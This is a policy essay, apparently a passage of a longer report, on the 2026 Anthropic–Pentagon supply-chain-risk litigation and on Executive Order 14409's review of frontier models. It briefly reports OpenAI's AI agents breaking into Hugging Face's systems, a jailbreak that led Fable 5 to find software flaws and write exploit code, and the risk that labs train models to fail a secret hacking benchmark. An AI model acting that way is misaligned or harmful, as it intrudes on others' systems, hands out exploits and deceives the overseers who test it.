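American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for top-secret work. Anthropic's usage policy was looser for the military than for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would pick a target and attack it without a person making the decision. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

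In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI website. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

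Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each exception. He said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. That objection could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, he said AI makes new kinds possible that existing law does not address. An agency that promised to obey the law could still buy phone location records, for example, and have a model turn them into a file on every resident.

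The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two prohibitions would have barely restricted the Pentagon in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to set them.

### The breakdown in February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that shuts a supplier out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions.

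Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to make the designation. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold tyres to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

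Agencies began to comply within hours. The Treasury, the State Department and a housing finance regulator were among those that stopped using Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million maximum of its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon.

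The written justification was completed one business day after the announcement, on Monday 2 March. It was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and he cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

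### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the statutes differ. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out the newer statute, and Lin's judgment sets out the older one.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
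| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and a chance to reply first, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

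Both laws require the official to find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the older law described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic is an American company that had openly disagreed about a contract.

Trump and Hegseth made what securitization theory calls a securitizing move. They presented a supplier's terms as a threat to soldiers' lives and used that claim to set aside the usual procedure for barring a contractor, which includes notice and a chance to respond. Federal agencies accepted the claim at once, but the judges were harder to persuade because they could ask for evidence.

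### The first rulings

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March suspending Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic and the designation under § 3252. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that she called the Pentagon's conduct "Orwellian" and found that its own records tied the designation to Anthropic's statements in the press. She left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

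Her injunction did not cover § 4713. On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend that designation while they considered the case. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and, without answering them, compared the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. They thought Anthropic's losses would be mainly financial. Amodei himself had said that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and there was some evidence that Anthropic's refusal had attracted new ones. A suspension, however, would have made the military keep dealing with a supplier it did not want during "a significant ongoing military conflict". The judges agreed to hear the case quickly because Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm.

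The two rulings left Anthropic unable to sign new defence contracts but able to keep working for other agencies, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

At the hearing on 19 May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto" and might build red lines into Claude without the military's knowledge. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government unhappy with a model can choose not to buy it. Judge Gregory Katsas was unconvinced by the argument that Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivering it. He said the military would need a new model within about three months, and that it would be "totally different". Judge Karen Henderson called the supply-risk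 designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice.

### Lin's judgment

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She mainly found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin pointed out that the restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and raised Anthropic's security clearances. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and the ban came the day after Amodei's public statement.

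She also found that the government should have warned Anthropic and let it respond, because the company could easily have corrected the memo's main error. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Michael told the court on 17 March that Anthropic might well shut off Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he raised only the risk that a future update could contain something harmful.

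Lin held that under § 3252, openly insisting on a contract term does not make a company an adversary that may commit sabotage. She also found procedural failures. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it himself. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measure. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on all business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

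Lin gave weight to signs that officials did not believe their own warning. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a threat, and the government later discussed joint work on Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. The first sign is weaker than Lin suggests, because a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and its dependence makes the distrust more serious. Michael's email is harder to explain, because a company that was planning sabotage would not be stopped by a contract, yet Michael was ready to sign one with Anthropic two days after calling it an "unacceptable national security threat" on 2 March.

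### The appeal court's decision

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. Katsas's majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under § 4713. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a disagreement over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. The Pentagon therefore could not be sure the model would work when needed.

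Lin had considered similar evidence and found it weak. The refusals she examined were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software supplier. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

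The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority thought weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job.

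The two decisions are partly compatible. The newer law covers "any person", so it can apply to a company that isn't an adversary. Lin also had to judge the government-wide ban and the ban on business with contractors, while the appeal concerned only the exclusion from Pentagon work. But the courts disagree on motive. The majority's explanation works well for the Pentagon, which had an obvious reason to avoid a supplier that rejected its terms. It doesn't explain why a housing regulator also had to give up Claude, and Lin's explanation of that is more convincing.

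Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, the company says that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says that Defense Secretary Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that other contractors now know less about what could get them excluded.

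The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own supply chain, but Lin's judgment blocks the wider bans.

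### Who should decide

The argument for the Pentagon starts from democratic control of the armed forces. Voters choose a president and a Congress, who decide what the military may do, and nobody elected Dario Amodei. If each supplier added its own conditions, officers would have to remember which model they could use for which lawful task, possibly during an attack. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business. He objects when a supplier that the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses".

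This worry is more serious for AI than for most equipment because a lab shapes how its model responds to requests, and even the lab cannot fully predict the result. Katsas and Rao both stressed that Claude is unpredictable and opaque, which AI safety researchers have long said about all large models. But the government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other opaque model. The concern is a good reason to test every supplier's models thoroughly rather than single out the company that stated its restrictions openly.

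The appeal to elected officials is also incomplete, because Congress writes the laws but the Pentagon decides how to interpret them, often in secret. Where Congress has not yet considered what AI can do, an "all lawful purposes" standard leaves the choice to the department that wants to use the technology, rather than to voters.

Anthropic's best argument is that a company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it thinks dangerous, and the customer may go elsewhere. This argument does not depend on whether Anthropic's two limits were wise. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI company it liked, so her judgment gave Anthropic no right to a contract, but she would not allow punishment that went far beyond ending the relationship.

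Punishing a supplier for the reasons it gives also deprives the military of information. Labs know best where their models fail, and Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly a warning that its product was not good enough for that use. Thirty-eight employees of leading AI companies wrote in a brief to Lin's court that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the risks of frontier AI. A lab that expects to lose billions of dollars for publicly describing a weakness may describe it less openly or not at all.

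### What the other labs accepted

Axios reports that the other model-makers, unlike Anthropic, accepted the "all lawful use" standard. OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included two principles close to Anthropic's, a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. He also said the Pentagon already reflected both in law and policy. If the protections go no further than existing law, they do not address Amodei's concern about surveillance that the law does not cover.

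OpenAI also relies on controlling its models' safety settings and on having its own engineers inside the military. Engineers who see how officers use a model can notice misuse that Anthropic could not, because Anthropic had no view of the military's prompts. But the engineers work there at the military's invitation, and secrecy rules would limit what they could tell anyone outside.

In a memo to his staff that leaked to the press, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said as "just straight up lies". His company had just lost the business to OpenAI, and the public still hasn't seen enough of the agreement to judge whether he was right.

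The D.C. Circuit's reasoning might give the Pentagon grounds to exclude OpenAI whenever the two have a dispute. The majority counted built-in restrictions that had stopped Claude from performing tasks as part of the risk. OpenAI can cause the same problem because it has full discretion over its safety settings, and ChatGPT also refuses some requests. Google, which reportedly agreed to adjust its settings at the government's request, would be safer from exclusion but would have less control over its model.

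### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon took about half a year to replace most of what Anthropic supplied. On 10 September Michael told reporters that the military had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and would finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the military had moved Maven, the Palantir system soldiers use to analyse battlefield data, months earlier.

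That was fast for a military computer system but slower than ordered. Trump's six-month deadline had passed in late August, and the Pentagon chief information officer's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed in early September. Meanwhile, the military kept using a model that Hegseth had declared a danger to it, during an armed conflict. Anthropic therefore had some leverage during those months, but it had promised an orderly handover and never tried to use that leverage.

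Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had staked his reputation on the change, so he was not a neutral judge. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of features such as tools for building AI agents, so the remark is weak evidence about which model is better.

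Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model. With several suppliers already on its networks, it could much more quickly replace the next one that refuses a demand. This weakens the bargaining position of OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic.

### What bargaining power is left

A lab keeps some power while it has something its rivals cannot supply. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. Within weeks, Amodei was discussing the model with senior White House officials. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. The government still wanted Anthropic's best tool for cyber defence, even though it had called the company untrustworthy. But such an advantage lasts only until a competitor catches up, and the government has other ways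 to apply pressure. In June, it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

Refusal can also attract other customers. After the ban, Amodei told employees that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes" and that its app had reached second place in the App Store. But a lab that can afford to lose the Pentagon's business might not survive also losing the business of every company that sells to the Pentagon. The legality of Hegseth's wider ban therefore matters more to the next lab that considers refusing than what happens to Anthropic's own contract.

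A single lab cannot limit how the military uses AI. Anthropic kept Claude out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the Pentagon got other frontier models on the terms it wanted. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had insisted on the same two exceptions, Hegseth could not have told Amodei that other suppliers never raised them. Some of their staff would have supported such a demand, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side. But the companies had a reason not to insist, since each stood to gain the work that Anthropic gave up.

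Congress could remove that incentive by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Those limits would bind the Pentagon no matter which model it bought, and elected officials would have set them.

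## How do security agencies now review new models?

While the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over military use of Claude, other officials began to worry that hackers could misuse its successor, Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the model could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders could fix them. Anthropic delayed the public release and gave about 150 cyber defence organizations a preview so they could fix their systems first.

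With a model like this, it matters who gets access first. A bank that uses it in May can fix a security flaw that an attacker would otherwise find in June. If both get it on the same day, the attacker has the advantage, because the bank has to fix every flaw to keep the attacker out. In April, Anthropic chose the first users by itself, but by July the government had taken over much of that choice.

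### From testing agreements to an executive order

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The agreements let government staff evaluate models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have carried out a dangerous request.

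The announcement describes "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay a release. But the White House was already considering such a power. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that the agreements came a day after reports of a possible order on cybersecurity and the pre-clearance of new models. It calls this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first to beat China.

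An early draft of the order gave the government 90 days with a model before release. Trump rejected it in May, a few hours before he was due to sign, and told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days. David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the cut a "game changer" because labs could now comply without delaying their releases.

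A short government review could plausibly add little delay, since a lab usually spends some weeks testing a finished model anyway and the government can test it at the same time. A ninety-day review would be harder to fit into that period, though it would delay the sale of only one model and need not stop the lab from training the next.

### One model's path through the order

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is three pages long and leaves most of the details to officials. To see how the order's parts fit together, suppose an American lab is finishing a model called Heron and wants to give it to its first outside users on 1 October.

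The lab can start by asking the government whether Heron is a "covered frontier model". The answer depends on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which might, for example, count how many machines Heron can take over on a copy of a company network. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks, decides whether Heron is above the threshold. The director must consult the White House's cyber and science advisers and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian systems. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so the lab might learn that Heron has the label without learning its score. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not qualify.

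Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a company can decline the programme but "can't decline the label". The order does allow a company's model to be labelled even if the company declines to take part. But the NSA needs a copy of Heron to test it, and before launch it would normally have to get one from the lab. A lab that declined would therefore be more likely to receive the label after release than before, and the order attaches no duty to the label.

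If Heron qualifies, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days, in this case from 1 September. Under the order, this period ends when the lab plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The public may have to wait longer, although news reports usually describe the period as the 30 days before public release. The government has to protect the lab's secrets, guard against insiders and limit what its staff do with the model. These protections matter because each additional copy gives spies another chance to steal the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting model details and threat data in federal systems could itself attract attackers.

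The reviewing agencies also have reason to want to use Heron themselves. On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An NSA analyst who spends September measuring how well Heron breaks into networks will also learn how useful it would be to the NSA.

On 1 October the trusted partners get access. The lab and the government choose these partners together, and the group might include a bank, a power company and a maker of hospital software. Each partner can use Heron to look for security holes in its own systems.

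Suppose Heron finds a flaw in a program that controls water pumps. The order creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse for such discoveries. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep organizations from scanning the same software twice, confirm that flaws are real, decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute them. A water company that has never heard of Heron could then receive the repair before an attacker finds the flaw. The NSA helps run the clearinghouse, but it also breaks into foreign networks and has sometimes kept flaws secret to do so. The order has no rule for cases where the NSA would rather use a flaw than repair it.

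The clearinghouse was due by 2 July, and the White House launched it in mid-July, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run it in 2027.

The lab could then release Heron to everyone on, say, 1 November, and nothing in the order lets an official refuse. Section 3(c) provides that the section does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause does not remove powers the government already had, and another clause preserves whatever authority departments already have by law. Section 3(c) is therefore narrower than the bar on mandatory licensing that a White House official later described. As is usual for executive orders, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court,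 so a lab could not sue the government for breaking section 3(c). Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cyber defenders could use it. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

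Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. The jailbroken Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

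Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the ban blocked foreigners' access to an ability they could get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had strong reason to play the finding down, but others can easily repeat the test, and Amazon took part in the review.

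Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers examined its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders could not compare this with a government report. In June, administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized by Gizmodo. The same story describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models. CAISI's reports were one of the few public measures of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, so the pause makes claims about the US-China AI race harder to check.

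To restore access to its models, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming work. The government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported.

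Anthropic had already cooperated much as the order describes. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. This did not protect the company three days after release. Drug regulators also recall approved drugs when new evidence turns up, but they tell the manufacturer and the public what the evidence is.

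The government has not published the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. They had never used one to cut off all foreigners from a product that had needed no licence the week before.

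Some observers suspected that the administration, which had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, was punishing the company again. The administration's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against this, though OpenAI received a request before launching its model, while Anthropic received a binding order after launching its own.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch when two White House offices asked the company to hold back the general release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government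 had tested and approved the model.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 partners. The company had expected that it might have to stage the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the arrangement in milder terms, as a preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

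CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. According to Fortune (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent, and OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release.

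CNBC's sources said in July that the administration had also begun to dictate which organizations could use the newest models first. The order had described this as a joint choice by the government and the developer.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to turn these improvised arrangements into a standing framework. On 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline", The Next Web reported. Officials went through it with a limited group of companies the next day and did not plan to publish it.

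Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended that meeting or heard about it. In Axios' *Scoop*, they describe a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. "Closed-source" means the developer keeps the weights and customers can use the model only through the developer's service or a chosen partner's. The sources said the framework does not clearly define the other two conditions. For example, a lab whose model was second best at hacking and tenth best at everything else could not tell from this definition whether its model was covered.

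The reported definition also differs from the order's, which relies on a measured level of cyber capability and makes no exception for open models, which anyone can download. The framework excludes open models and reportedly provides that nothing in it restricts them after release.

This exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours of receiving a letter, but nobody can recall a downloaded model, so a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. The exclusion makes sense as a concession to developers who feared that Washington would restrict open models, and as an admission that Chinese labs, which make many of the strongest open models, would not give them to the NSA. The agency can also download and test an open model without asking anyone, although by then attackers have it too.

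It is unclear whether the exclusion helps American companies that make open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some expect these companies to catch up more easily because they face fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. A hospital choosing between two models might well treat the review as a safety certificate, although the review tests whether an attacker could use a model to do harm, not whether its medical advice is good.

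Officials reportedly told companies to submit a version as close to release as possible. This lets reviewers test roughly what the public will get, but they see the model late, when the lab has already announced its plans and a serious problem would be expensive to fix. The order had allowed developers to consult the government about models still "under development".

During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the lab's own employees would have limited access. If these rules cover every copy of the model, not just the government's, they are the most demanding part of the framework. Labs use unreleased models in their own work, and most oversight proposals have ignored this even though it is dangerous. Nolan points out that an unreleased OpenAI model was involved when the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging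 Face, which hosts AI models. A month of limited access could also delay a lab that relies on its newest model to help build the next one, so the shorter review may slow labs more than Sacks expected. The review would not prevent incidents during the months of training and internal use before it starts.

### Is this licensing in all but name?

Critics on the left and the right call the result a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, described the order as a de facto licensing regime and treated the limits on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Adam Conner makes a longer case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do, because after 12 June every lab knew what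 could happen to a company that released a powerful model without the government's approval.

A licence usually means the law forbids an activity until an official permits it. Licensing systems also tend to have a known standard, a deadline and a way to appeal.

| Feature of licensing | Executive Order 14409 | Practice in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | Not required | Anthropic launched without it; OpenAI waited for a green light |
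| Standard | A secret threshold for the label, none for release | None published |
| Power to block | None created | Commerce cut off foreigners' access to two models |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days of government access | 18 days of controls on Fable 5; 13 days of limits on GPT-5.6 |
| Appeal | None | Private negotiation |

The administration's denial is accurate about the law that applied to OpenAI, which could legally have ignored the request. It is much less convincing about Anthropic. If Just Security has identified the right statute, the directive of 12 June was a licence requirement, although for foreign users rather than for release itself. Lutnick himself used the word "approve" for what followed. OpenAI had also watched its closest rival lose its best products overnight, so it would have been reckless to treat the next request as optional.

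However, two interventions in one month are not enough to establish a system. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, and *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) mentions no restrictions on it. The clearest test of whether the programme is voluntary would be whether the government did anything if a lab released a model as capable as Mythos without any review, but no lab has an obvious reason to try this.

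Legal limits help explain why the arrangement is informal. According to another Just Security article, the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without a statute, and courts would have stopped any attempt. Because a judge has little to strike down when a company agrees to a request, informality protects the government from the kind of ruling that Anthropic won in August over the supply-chain bans.

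The informal process is also worse for companies than licensing in some respects. An applicant for a formal licence knows which standard to meet and can demand reasons for a refusal, whereas a lab now has to guess what will satisfy the officials involved at the time. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes most AI regulation, told Nolan's publication that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's rules.

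Conner worries most about abuse. An administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other, or delay a lab while a competitor with ties to the president's family went ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened, but secret criteria would make such abuse hard to detect. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants Congress to attach conditions such as public disclosure and court review.

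Anthropic asks for much the same thing. In its statement on the day of the ban, it supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its motives are not purely public-spirited, since large labs can gain from regulation that smaller rivals struggle to afford. But the company was asking for a power that could be used against it, and it had helped officials develop the approach behind the order.

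The order could also turn into formal licensing later. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that section 3(c) rules out a drug-style regulator for AI, but that the benchmark provides what such a regulator would need most, a way to measure when a model has become dangerous. Congress would have to make the test mandatory and set consequences for failing it.

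### How much needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. A published list of hacking tasks would show foreign governments and criminals which techniques American testers can and can't detect, which is the advantage Tech Policy Press sees in classifying the benchmark. A lab that knew the tasks could also train its model to fail only those, avoid the label and release a model that was just as dangerous. Even if a lab was honest, the tasks might end up in its training data and inflate its model's score.

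The government can keep parts of the framework secret and publish the rest, as examination boards do when they withhold their questions but publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the appeals procedure. Cato Institute (2026) accepts that officials should protect details that would help an attacker, but finds no justification for withholding the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art". Those definitions would not help an attacker. It is less clear whether the government should publish the exact threshold, because a lab could then train a model to score just below it.

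Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test works. If it misses an important kind of attack, the officials who wrote it may not notice, and the independent researchers who might have told them have not seen it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for the world's most important technology. Combining secrecy with voluntary participation is worse than either alone, because outsiders cannot tell whether a lab has declined. The public can judge a voluntary programme if it knows who has joined and what they agreed to, and it can more easily trust a secret test that every developer is legally required to take.

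The secrecy is also a problem for foreign developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that they would have to submit their models to an American spy agency for tests they may not see, which their own governments might regard as a security risk.

Ropes & Gray also notes that the criteria will not go through notice and comment, the usual procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed standard and must consider the public's objections. In terms of securitization theory, notice and comment is the normal rule that the government has set aside. The order presents the change as voluntary collaboration and names no enemy in its section on model review, so its language fits risk-based framing, but its procedures are those of a security agency. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to move the work to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

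Officials had still not published the review framework by mid-October, despite pressure to do so. On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked the Commerce Department for the complete text in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). In September, a coalition from the left and the right called for publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Labs that officials had not briefed had to work out from press leaks whether their next models were covered.

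## Does the security framing displace catastrophic-risk concerns or absorb them?

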